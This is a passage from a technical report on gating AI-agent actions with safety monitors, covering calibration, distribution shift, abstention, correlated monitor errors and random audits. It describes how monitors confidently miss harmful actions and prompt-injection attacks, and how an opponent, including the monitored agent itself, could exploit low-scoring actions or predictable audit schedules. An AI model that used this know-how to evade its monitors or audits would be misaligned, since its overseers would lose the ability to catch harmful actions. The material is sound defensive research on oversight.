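These classifiers choose between many labels, though. When a guard model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the gap between its two raw outputs is the log odds of its score, so ranking actions by the gap gives the same order as ranking them by the score.

Temperature scaling has little effect on abstention for the same reason. Rabanser and Papernot show that with two labels, a model's confidence after scaling is

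$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where Δ is the gap between the raw outputs and T is the temperature. A higher T can greatly reduce the ECE of an overconfident model, but a larger gap still gives a higher confidence. Scaling can therefore change the gate's decisions only by moving scores across fixed cut-offs.

With three or more labels, changing the temperature can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the classifier would accept the second input first. Such swaps are rare because they require an unusual combination of raw outputs.

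Rabanser and Papernot also tested classifiers on changed inputs. They distorted simple artificial data, added noise, blur and other corruption to photographs, and had a model detect cancer in tissue images from a hospital it had not seen before. In each case, the classifier's accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking of its answers would achieve, and for the photographs the shortfall grew with the corruption. The classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence on some of the changed inputs, so declining the low-confidence ones no longer removed the hard cases. At the company, the number of escalations could therefore stay the same while more harmful actions got through.

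Heng and Soh explain that the best possible score for ranking answers and deciding which to accept is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common such an input is among those the classifier gets right with how common it is among those it gets wrong. They estimate the ratio by comparing an input's distance to past correct answers with its distance to past mistakes. Their methods did better than existing ones on images and text, including when the inputs changed. The company would find this hard to copy because its labels include only one harmful action from the lowest range, too few to show what missed harmful actions look like.

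### Reweighting old labels

If familiar kinds of action have become more or less common, the company can adjust for this without new harm labels. Conformal methods for covariate shift weight each held-out example by the ratio of how common similar inputs are now to how common they were before. One way to estimate these weights is to train a classifier to tell old traffic from new.

To allow at most 1% of harmful actions, the ordinary rule counts the harmful examples that score no higher than the new action, adds one for the action itself, and allows the action only if the result is at most 1% of n + 1. The reweighted version replaces these counts with sums of weights.

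With 199 harmful examples, the ordinary rule can allow some actions of every kind. Suppose 40 of the examples come from the shared server, which agents now use three times as often as before. Those 40 have a weight of 3 each and the other 159 have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 279. A new action on the shared server adds its own weight of 3, which is 3 out of 282, or 1.06%, so the gate has to escalate it even if it has the lowest score of all. For any other action, the figure can be as low as 1 in 280, or 0.36%. The gate therefore becomes more cautious about the actions that the old labels underrepresent.

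Reweighting can't help with actions that have no counterpart in the old labels, because there is nothing to give more weight to. It also depends on the weights being right. Priye and colleagues tested this on a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents the system knows. The gate was supposed to be right about at least 90% of the requests it did not abstain on.

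In the ordinary data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. When Priye and colleagues raised this share to 30% and kept the old thresholds, only 75.3% of the answers were right. Raising the share changes how common each kind of request is, so reweighting can correct for it. They then simulated a change in the relation between input and outcome by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors. The table shows how well different ways of responding worked.

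| Change | Response | Correct answers | Requests answered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers now wrong | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers now wrong | New labels | None | 0% |

Exact weights restored the guarantee, but the gate answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, which are usually all a real company would have, the gate answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

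Reweighting doesn't help with the second kind of change, because the inputs haven't changed and every weight is 1. New labels worked at a severity of 5% but led to total abstention at 10%. If one in ten confident answers is wrong whatever its score, no threshold can bring the error rate safely below 10%. Total abstention was probably the right response to that target, although a company that weighs errors and abstentions differently might accept a higher error rate.

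Priye and colleagues also measured how quickly a builder would notice a change. Their detector labelled 5% of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 points. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had become wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

These experiments concern intents rather than harm, and errors were far more common in them than at the company, so their figures don't predict how well a monitoring gate would do. But reweighting would fail for the same reason if the relation between the inputs and harm changed.

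### Auditing the old monitor with new labels

A company that can label some new traffic could retrain its monitor, but that may take more labels than it has. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the old classifier and training a second model to predict when it is wrong. One part of the new labels trains this audit model, which can use the input, the old classifier's confidence and how unusual the input is. The other part sets a conformal threshold.

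When the monitor chooses between two labels, the audit model's estimate directly gives a new score. If the monitor labels an action harmless and the audit model estimates a 97% chance that this is right, the new probability of harm is 3%. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change how the actions are ranked, because the audit model can give different estimates for two actions that had the same old score.

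As with the surgical videos, a conformal guarantee that holds on average can hide errors on the hardest cases. Zhou and colleagues found this in tissue images from the same collection that Rabanser and Papernot used. Zhou's team trained the old classifier on one hospital's images, then tested it on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another hospital.

All the methods reached the 90% target on average. But standard conformal prediction included the true label too rarely on images where the old classifier was unreliable, and temperature scaling did not fix this. A retrained classifier produced sets that were larger than necessary, which would mean extra escalations for a gate. The audited versions included the true label more often on those images, with sets about as small as the standard ones.

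One version of the method also gives a guarantee for the unreliable cases alone, but this guarantee weakens quickly if the audit model is inaccurate. Suppose the old classifier is unreliable on 10% of the traffic and the audit model puts 2% of all items in the wrong group. The guarantee for the unreliable group then falls from the 90% target to 68%.

This method would be hard to use at the company because harmful actions are rare there. The experiment on tissue images used between 200 and 2,000 new labels. A random sample of 2,000 of the company's actions would include about four harmful ones, far too few to train an audit model to predict which harmful actions the monitor misses.

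### Raising caution when the traffic looks different

Detectors can flag a change in the traffic without new harm labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a method based on coverage, the share of inputs on which the model's confidence passes a given threshold. The method chooses several thresholds using a sample of ordinary data and calculates a bound on the coverage expected at each. In use, it checks the latest window of inputs against these bounds and raises an alarm if the window systematically violates them. In tests on photographs, with changes ranging from simple noise to adversarial alterations, it worked better overall than existing detectors and needed much less computation.

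This kind of check would quickly detect the company's change in base rate. A window of 10,000 actions, or about two and a half hours of traffic, normally contains about 10 with scores above 0.8. If harm rose to 1% of traffic, there would be about 34. But the harmless new command from the earlier example would cause the same jump. The alarm shows only that the traffic has changed, so the builder needs labels to find out whether the scores are now too high or too low.

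Detectors that use only the monitor's scores can also miss the changes that matter most. If a new agent took 100 extra harmful actions a day and the monitor scored them all near zero, the share of actions in the lowest range would rise from 95% to 95.005%. If the relation between input and harm changes while the inputs stay the same, the scores don't change, so even a perfect detector of this type would raise no alarm.

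The company also has to decide what should happen when an alarm goes off. Escalating everything costs 100,000 a day, so one day of a false alarm would cost about as much as ten ordinary days. It would be cheaper to escalate only the kinds of action that have become more common and use the reviewers' decisions as labels. The company can relax the gate once it has enough labels to show that these actions are safe.

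### What abstention can guarantee when inputs change arbitrarily

Suppose the company's labels include many deletions of up to 100 files, all harmless, and a new agent starts deleting 10,000 files at a time. The labels fit the rule that all deletions are harmless, but they also fit the rule that deletions of more than 1,000 files are harmful. More labels for small deletions can't show which rule is correct. A monitor that has to classify every deletion could be wrong about all the large ones, but a gate that can escalate them doesn't have to choose between the rules.

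*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general guarantee. Its method takes labelled examples of old inputs and unlabelled examples of new ones. It picks a rule that fits the labels, then looks for other rules that fit them about as well but disagree with the first on the new inputs. It abstains where the rules disagree. At the company, the method would escalate the large deletions and keep deciding the small ones.

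The method is guaranteed to make few errors on the new inputs it decides and to rarely abstain on inputs of the old kind. This holds for any change in the inputs, even if an attacker with full knowledge of the system chooses the new inputs. Without the limit on abstention, the task would be trivial, because a gate that always abstains never makes an error.

A method must be able to abstain, and it must also see unlabelled examples of new inputs before deciding on them. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) reports that the unlabelled examples have been proven necessary. A gate that decides on each action as it arrives would therefore have to hold the first actions of a new kind, or collect examples of them in advance.

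The tradeoff is lower coverage, because the method has a guaranteed low abstention rate only on the old kind of traffic. On new traffic, that rate may rise by up to the total variation distance, which measures how much the two distributions differ. If half of a new agent's actions were unlike any of the old agent's, the gate might have to escalate 50,000 actions a day.

The limit on errors is also weak for rare harm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* gives it as √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. If d were 100, getting the limit down to 1% would take a million examples. Since less than 1% of its traffic is harmful, the company could already keep its errors below 1% of traffic by allowing everything.

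The guarantee also assumes that old labels are still informative about new inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that if an adversary picks the test inputs, learning needs some relationship between the training labels and the test labels. If a command that used to be harmless is now harmful, every rule that fits the old labels may give the same wrong answer, and nothing would cause the method to abstain.

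*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on the same theory to detect changes that are likely to damage a classifier's predictions. This would be a better trigger for caution than an alarm for any change, but the test covers only changes in the inputs.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the result from single decisions to sequences of actions. A system learns from recordings that show an expert's situations and actions, and from recordings of the same expert in a new environment that show only the situations. It then acts until one of several policies consistent with the first set of recordings would do something different, at which point it stops. For example, a car that learned to drive on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard.

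Goel and colleagues prove that the number of competing policies needed doesn't depend on the task's length. Their method avoids the growth in recordings that comes with checking each step separately, where the number required increases with the square of the task's length. The result suggests a gate could monitor a whole agent session and stop it at the first sign of an unfamiliar situation. But the company would need recordings of trustworthy behaviour in the new setting, which it may not have if it has just replaced its agent.

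### How long a measured error stays useful

If only the base rate changes, the company can still use its old calibration measurement to decide how cautious the gate should be, as long as it updates the odds. The same is true when familiar kinds of action become more or less common, but only if the company has measured the error separately for each kind or can estimate the weights for the new mix well. Even a low ECE doesn't measure the monitor's error on kinds of action that were absent from the labeled data. The gate should escalate those actions until the company has labels for them.

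If the relation between input and harm changes, the company can detect this only with new labels. It needs to detect only changes large enough to alter a decision, so the slow detection of small changes that Priye and colleagues found matters less. In the lowest range, the rate of harm would have to rise from 0.05% to 1% to alter the decision. If the company labelled 400 random actions from this range every day, it would have a 91% chance of finding at least two harmful ones on the first day after such a rise. With the rate at 0.05%, it would find two or more only about once every two months. The labels would still arrive too late to prevent the roughly 950 harmful actions that the gate would allow on that first day.

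When the company replaces the agent, it should not assume that any of the old measurements apply, but it doesn't have to repeat them all before the gate can allow actions again. It can escalate everything at first, then reopen the lowest range once reviewers have labeled 381 actions from that range and found them all harmless. If the new agent is as safe there as the old one, there is an 83% chance that the first 381 will all be harmless. The new agent would produce that many actions in about six minutes, so the delay would depend almost entirely on how fast the reviewers work. If a harmful action cost 10,000 instead of 100, the company would need about 38,000 labels, and might do better to keep the old agent until it had them.

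## Whether calibration holds on rare, dangerous inputs

The company's worst mistakes involve harmful actions that score near zero, because the gate allows them without review. A rule that sets caution from measured error can respond to these mistakes only if the measurement includes them. The company has labelled 2,000 actions from its lowest score range and found only one harmful action, so it has very little evidence about them. Summarising the error as a single average hides most of that evidence.

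### How confident misses disappear in an average

Writing the ECE as a sum over single actions shows why. Let sᵢ be the score of action i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Big|\sum_{i \in b} (y_i - s_i)\Big|$$

where N is the number of actions and b runs over the score ranges. Adding one harmful action changes the sum inside its range by 1 − sᵢ, which is at most 1. Adding m of them can therefore raise the absolute values by at most m in total, and the ECE by at most m/N. It hardly matters how certain the monitor was, because a missed action that scored 0.001 adds almost as much as one that scored a billionth.

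Biswas (2026) proves a version of this result in *Confidently Wrong*. If the number of confident misses stays fixed while harmless traffic grows, the misses' contribution to the ECE shrinks towards zero, even though the monitor is as wrong about each miss as before.

Suppose the company's agents start taking 100 more harmful actions a day, and the monitor scores them all near zero. The lowest range then holds 95,100 actions, of which 147.5 are harmful. The ECE of the corrected monitor rises from 0 to 100/100,100, or about 0.001. If the company uses this as its margin, the allow threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.009. The gate still allows all 100 actions, and the daily cost rises from 9,750 to 19,750. Rothblum and Yona's ECE rule would not move the threshold until there were about 1,010 such misses a day.

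Confident misses can even lower the ECE. If the monitor had predicted 147.5 harmful actions in the lowest range when there were only 47.5, the 100 extra misses would have made its prediction correct.

If each harmful action counts as a loss of 100, allowing actions in the lowest range is still the right decision, because the gate can't distinguish the harmful ones from the others. If the loss is 1,000, the allow threshold is 0.001, and the same hidden error matters much more.

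| Cost of a harmful action | Cost of allowing the range, before | Cost of allowing it, after | Cost of reviewing it, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4,750 | 14,750 | 95,100 |
| 1,000 | 47,500 | 147,500 | 95,100 |

The rate of harm in the range has risen from 0.0005 to 0.00155, above the threshold of 0.001, so the gate should escalate all 95,100 actions instead of allowing them. A margin of 0.001 would make it do so by lowering the threshold almost to zero, but the company would have to know its ECE that precisely. If the company labelled another 2,000 actions from the range, it would expect to find about three harmful ones, with an 18% chance of finding at most one. Even if it found three, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0.0005 to 0.0044, so it still couldn't tell whether to allow or escalate the range.

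### Measurements on real detectors

Biswas measured how three released prompt-injection monitors score the attacks they miss. Prompt injection is text that tries to redirect an AI system from its task. Biswas set each monitor's cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard test set, then kept that cut-off for other kinds of input. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. But wherever there were enough misses to measure, their average score was about 0.01 or less, which means the monitors rated them as almost certainly safe.

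Missed attacks score low partly by definition, since they have to fall below the cut-off, and the cut-offs were between 0.004 and 0.028. Biswas therefore checked how far below the cut-off they fell, and found average scores between a half and a thirtieth of it. The misses also mattered in practice. When Biswas tried the attacks on two small language models, about four in ten worked, and the attacks that the two better detectors missed worked about as often as the ones those detectors caught.

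Biswas compared the pooled ECE with an attack-conditional calibration error, which uses only the attacks. The correct score for an attack is always 1, so this error is the average distance between the attacks' scores and 1. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one detector had a pooled ECE of 0.062 but an attack-conditional error of 0.907. The dilution result explains the difference, because 60 attacks among 838 items can add at most 0.072 to the pooled ECE.

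On another set, where 150 of 928 items were attacks, the same detector's error was 0.997 on the attacks and 0.159 overall. The overall error nearly equals the share of attacks in the set, 0.162, so it mainly measures how many attacks Biswas included. At the company's base rate of 0.002, an error of 0.907 on harmful actions would add less than 0.002 to the ECE. Guard models can have the same problem without it showing in their published average ECEs.

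### Why escalating more doesn't reach them

Lowering the allow threshold makes the gate escalate more actions, but those scoring near zero reach reviewers last, after nearly everything else. If the monitor ranks actions in the company's lowest score range no better than chance, reviewers have to check about 645 of them to find one harmful action. Those reviews aren't worthwhile when a harmful action counts as a loss of 100. If the harmful actions that the monitor confidently misses score even lower than the typical harmless action, the first reviews will find even fewer of them.

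Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this problem for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below some level τ. They give each answer a margin, which is the classifier's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ, so the accuracy of the remaining answers is

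$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr[\text{margin} \ge \tau]}{\Pr[\text{margin} \ge \tau] + \Pr[\text{margin} \le -\tau]}$$

Suppose the margins in a group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If their mean is 1, accuracy is 84% without abstention and 96% when τ is 1. If their mean is −0.5, the same τ lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because abstention removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions under a mild condition on their shape, accuracy rises steadily with abstention if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower.

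They found both patterns in real data. In identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more. On online comments labelled for toxicity, the worst-served group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all items raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised another group's more, from 77% to 95%.

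Harmful actions are often a group on which a monitor has low accuracy. The company's monitor gives a high score to only about 60 of the original 200 harmful actions a day. Escalating more actions can't let more harmful ones through, so the company loses only reviewers' time. But as it escalates more, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the monitor made confidently. Jones and colleagues largely fixed this problem by training classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group. Abstention then helped every group, but this method required knowing the groups during training.

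Lowering a monitor's threshold can catch some of the attacks it confidently misses. Biswas also used a general language model as a detector. On the set with 150 attacks, it missed 81% of them, yet it scored a random attack above a random harmless document 91% of the time. Its scores were squeezed towards zero, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. The three dedicated detectors ranked the attack higher only 42% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance, so changing the threshold could do little for them. A builder needs labelled harmful examples to find out which of these problems a monitor has.

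### Measuring the error on harmful examples only

The attack-conditional error is computed only on harmful actions, so harmless traffic doesn't dilute it. Before the 100 extra misses, the company's harmful actions have an average corrected score of about 0.19, which gives an error of 0.81. The misses raise the error to 0.87, a much larger change than the 0.001 change in the ECE.

However, the company's monitor was perfectly calibrated by range even though its attack-conditional error was 0.81. When harm is rare and hard to recognise, correct probabilities are low even for actions that turn out to be harmful. A company that used 0.81 as its margin would escalate everything. A monitor that scored every action 1 would have an attack-conditional error of zero but would be useless.

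Meteorologists and economists call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after disasters, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) write in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." In their simulation, one forecaster made the best possible predictions and another added 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecasts and 2.51 for the exaggerated ones. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the average errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the exaggerated forecasts looked better.

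*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. But that is an ordinary calibration check, so the dilution returns. Lerch and colleagues favour proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by giving honest probabilities, with extra weight on extremes. The total penalty for the gate's decisions works this way, because it adds 100 for every missed harm but also adds a penalty for every needless review.

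The attack-conditional error is still useful for comparing monitors, as long as the builder also reports false alarms at the same cut-off. One of Biswas's detectors missed 69% of the attacks in the set of 150 and flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained suspicious-looking words. Making its gate more cautious would have increased the false alarms without catching most of the attacks it missed.

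### Calibration within subgroups

The 100 misses would be easier to find if they had something in common. Suppose they all handle passwords, as do 1,000 harmless actions in the lowest range. Then about 9% of these 1,100 actions are harmful. Escalating all of them costs 1,100 a day and prevents a loss of about 10,000. Labeling 32 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action.

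Multicalibration extends this idea to many groups at once, which may overlap. It requires the scores to match the frequencies within every group on a list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a definition that, for a sample of traffic, amounts to

$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Big|\sum_{i \in b,\; i \in g} (y_i - s_i)\Big|$$

where g runs over the groups. The inner sum covers only one group, but the divisor is still the whole of the traffic, so small groups suffer from dilution here too. The 100 misses add only 0.001 to this measure, just as they did to the ECE. The company should divide by the size of the group instead, which gives an error of about 0.09.

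Guaranteeing calibration for many groups also takes more labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that, in the worst case, an error of at most ε requires on the order of 1/ε³ labeled examples if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.001, that is a billion examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a short, fixed list of groups, the requirement stays at 1/ε².

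Correcting many groups is practical where labels are plentiful. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method in use at web scale, which significantly outperformed Platt scaling in live tests on 24 of 27 models. But no correction can raise the scores in a group where nobody has found any harm. The company also needs the right group on its list. If the 100 misses were spread evenly over 95 groups of about 1,000 actions, each group would contain about one extra harmful action, and its rate of harm would stay far below 0.01.

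### A second monitor

A second monitor might catch what the first one misses. Suppose it checks the 95,100 actions that the gate would allow and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The company would pay for about 950 extra reviews a day, so the second monitor would have to catch at least ten of the 147.5 harmful actions to cover that cost. If it caught half of them, it would save about 7,300 a day before review costs.

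This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two models that return only probabilities with three language models that reason before answering, using essays, chatbot replies and similar material to be graded. When Jev, one of the probability models, made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%. For the other probability model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

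Passing uncertain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the right answers. Larger models from the same vendors repeated the errors too. If a second monitor at the company repeated 96% of the first one's misses, it would catch about six harmful actions a day and cost more than it saved. Grading essays is a different task from detecting harm, so the real figure could be much better or worse. Still, all of Biswas's detectors, from two vendors, did badly on the same set of 150 attacks, and so did the language model.

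Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a group of language-model judges provides. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving five open models two different prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

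Choosing a second monitor from a different vendor may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found about the same correlation within one company as between companies. Both found that accurate models share more of their errors. Pairs of one leading and one open model had an error correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker monitor of a different kind may be a better second check than another strong one. The gate should escalate when either monitor raises an alarm, since a majority vote would let through inputs that most monitors miss.

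### A novelty signal

Another option is to flag actions unlike those the company has seen, whether or not they look harmful. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on safe text and had it flag anything that deviated strongly. Across 18 benchmarks, the detector matched or beat specialised safety models, with up to 40 times fewer false alarms. This approach needs no examples of harm, the data the company lacks most.

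*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes such a signal in a commercial guardrail. The system represents each conversation as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps conversations whose distance exceeds that of 99% of the training data, and people then decide whether a cluster of them is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. At the company, a 1% cut-off would send about 950 ordinary actions a day to reviewers, so this signal would also have to catch about ten harmful ones to justify those reviews.

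A novelty signal can't detect harmful actions that look ordinary, such as a routine command that deletes the wrong customer's folder. It can also miss the same actions the monitor misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors test whether a model's internal representation is unusual or its prediction is unconfident. When the monitor confidently rates a harmful action as safe, the second test won't flag it, and the first won't either if the monitor never learned the features that make the action different. The company should therefore build the signal from something other than its monitor.

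Novelty is also a poor predictor of which inputs a monitor will get wrong. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the original attacks from each of the other sets, and it separated them almost perfectly every time, even for a set on which the detectors missed only 1% to 14% of attacks.

### Random audits of allowed actions

Unlike these remedies, random audits don't depend on a guess about what the misses have in common. The company picks some of the allowed actions at random and has someone investigate them with more time and information than the gate had.

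If a share r of the allowed actions is harmful, the probability that n random audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With the 100 extra misses, r is 147.5/95,100, and a 95% chance takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00155)} \approx 1{,}930$$

audits. At the old rate of 0.0005, it would have taken about 5,990.

At the old rate, 1,930 audits would find at least one harmful action 62% of the time, so finding one isn't evidence that the rate has changed. To distinguish the two rates, the company could audit about 9,350 actions and raise an alarm if nine or more were harmful. The chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the change would each be below 5%. Spread over ten days, the audits would cost 935 a day. If a harmful action costs 1,000, escalating the range in response to an alarm could save the company over 50,000 a day.

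The audits don't have to treat all actions alike. The company can check suspicious groups more often, provided that it knows each action's chance of selection and weights the results by the inverse of that chance. If action i has a probability πᵢ of being audited, the estimated number of harmful actions is

$$\sum_{i \text{ audited}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is right on average because each harmful action enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then counts as 1/πᵢ, so its expected contribution is 1.

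Suppose the company audits 20% of the 1,100 password actions and 2% of the other 94,000, or 2,100 actions in all. It finds 20 harmful actions in the first group and one in the second. The weighted estimate is 20 × 5 + 1 × 50 = 150, close to the true 147.5. Without weights, the company would see 21 harmful actions among 2,100, conclude that 1% of its allowed traffic was harmful and expect 951 harmful actions a day.

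Auditing one group of actions more often also makes the estimate more precise if harmful actions are concentrated in that group. If the company selects each action independently, the standard deviation of the daily estimate is about 52 with these rates, compared with 81 for the same number of audits spread evenly. If the company guessed wrong and none of the harmful actions involved passwords, the standard deviation would be about 85, only slightly worse than with even auditing. But every allowed action must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody checks. Incident reports can't replace audits because nobody knows how likely a given harm is to be reported, which was also the weakness of the feedback rules.

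The same weights matter for the attack-conditional error. Only one of the company's 101 harmful examples is from the lowest range, so the unweighted average error is about 0.64, while the true error is 0.81. Harmful actions found in random audits are also the right ones for testing a second monitor or a novelty signal, since they show what the first monitor misses.

### Where a calibration-driven rule helps

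The calibration measurements are still useful. The company needed only a thousand labels to find that scores between 0.002 and 0.01 were too low, because errors of this kind are common. These scores were also close enough to the allow threshold for the correction to change the gate's decision. The company should therefore keep correcting its scores and adding a margin where labels are scarce.

Rothblum and Yona cite a similar case from medicine, a study of British patients in which the Framingham score, a standard estimate of cardiovascular risk, was consistently too high. At treatment thresholds of around 20% and above, using the score was worse than ignoring it. The error was visible in ordinary patient records, and adjusting the scores or the threshold could correct it. A more cautious threshold also helped in Rothblum and Yona's own test on head-injury patients, but deaths among those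 patients were common enough for the calibration error to be visible.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Calibration describes how often a monitor is wrong over a given mix of inputs. An opponent, either an outside attacker or the monitored agent itself, can change that mix, so even a large number of labels from yesterday's traffic puts no limit on today's rate of harm. A kind of harmful action that reliably scores near zero might appear once a month in random traffic, but an opponent who discovers it can repeat it all day. About 912 repetitions a day would raise the rate of harm in the company's lowest range from 0.05% to 1%, the point at which the gate should stop allowing anything in that range.

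An opponent can also adapt to the audits. If the company audits only on weekdays, or always samples the same groups, the opponent can act on weekends or in other groups. The company should therefore choose what to audit at random and keep the selection secret until the gate has decided.

Audits are better at exposing a repeated attack than a single one. With a 2% audit rate, a harmful action that happens once has a 2% chance of being sampled, and it would have to happen 149 times for the chance of sampling at least one occurrence to reach 95%. If a single occurrence could do irreparable damage, the company needs a fixed rule that denies the action or sends it to a reviewer, whatever its score.

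## Building and testing the complete rule

The company can combine these methods into one rule, but the order matters. Adding a margin before correcting the scores would guard against error that the correction could remove. The certificate could also overstate how safe the gate was if the company used the same labels to choose the threshold and to certify it.

| Step | The company's choice | Sign of trouble | Fallback |
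|---|---|---|---|
| Set the costs | Losses of 100, 5 and 1, so cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.8 | A plausible change in the losses would change the decision for most traffic | Fixed rules for actions too harmful to price |
| Measure the error | Labelled samples from each score range, with boundaries at the cut-offs | Two people often label the same action differently | A clearer definition of harm, then new labels |
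| Correct the scores | One probability for each range | Fresh labels don't match the predicted harm among allowed actions | Escalate the affected range |
| Add a margin | A 95% interval for each range | The interval for a large range includes the cut-off | More labels, with escalation until they arrive |
| Certify a limit | At most 0.5% harmful in the lowest range | The range fails on fresh labels | Escalate the range |
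| Audit | 400 allowed actions a day | Two or more harmful actions in a day | 1,000 extra labels, then escalate the range if four or more are harmful |
| Plan for missing evidence | Escalate any action without a valid score | A full review queue | Fewer permissions for the agent |

The margins come from the section on turning the remaining error into a more cautious threshold, the certified limit from the section on labelled examples, and the audits from the section on rare, dangerous inputs. The limit of 0.5% is half the rate at which reviews become worthwhile. With 2,000 newly labelled examples, the lowest range passes if at most four are harmful. If the true rate is still 0.05%, the chance of passing is over 99%.

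Disagreement about labels can undermine all the later steps. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 actions by coding agents as each of three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Turan had chosen mostly hard cases, and people might agree more than these simulated reviewers did. But if two reviewers at the company differed that much, its measured calibration error would depend mainly on who did the labelling.

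The company also has to repeat the measurements whenever the monitor changes, even if the new version ranks actions just as well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One probe's threshold flagged 1.01% of harmless inputs before an update to the underlying model and 15.12% after it, although the probe's ranking had barely changed. A similar jump at the company would cause about 14,000 extra false alarms a day. In another test, an update made the threshold too lenient.

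A monitor can also fail to return a score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that models which reason before answering can reach their output limit before giving a verdict. The surrounding software then treats the empty reply as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), OpenAI's o3 gave no valid scores in 100 attempts. To return a valid score half the time, it needed about 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts but 117 for harmful prompts with attack text attached. A limit that works in tests on ordinary traffic could therefore fail on attacks, so the gate should escalate when a score is missing.

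### Reviewer load

If each review takes three minutes, one person can do 160 in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how many people the company would need.

| Gate | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected scores, no margin | 1,900 | 95 | 12 |
| Uncorrected scores, margin of 0.008 | 4,900 | 245 | 31 |
| Corrected scores, separate margins | 5,000 | 250 | 32 |
| Uncorrected scores, margin of 0.01 | 99,900 | 4,995 | 625 |

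Raising the margin from 0.008 to 0.01 multiplies the workload by 20. If an automatic rule made that change after the company had hired 32 reviewers, the reviewers would have about nine seconds for each action.

Reviewers probably become less careful long before that, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did over a long session. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. A company might therefore get more careful reviews by asking about a whole plan once than by asking about each command in it, though people may reject more plans simply because plans contain more to object to.

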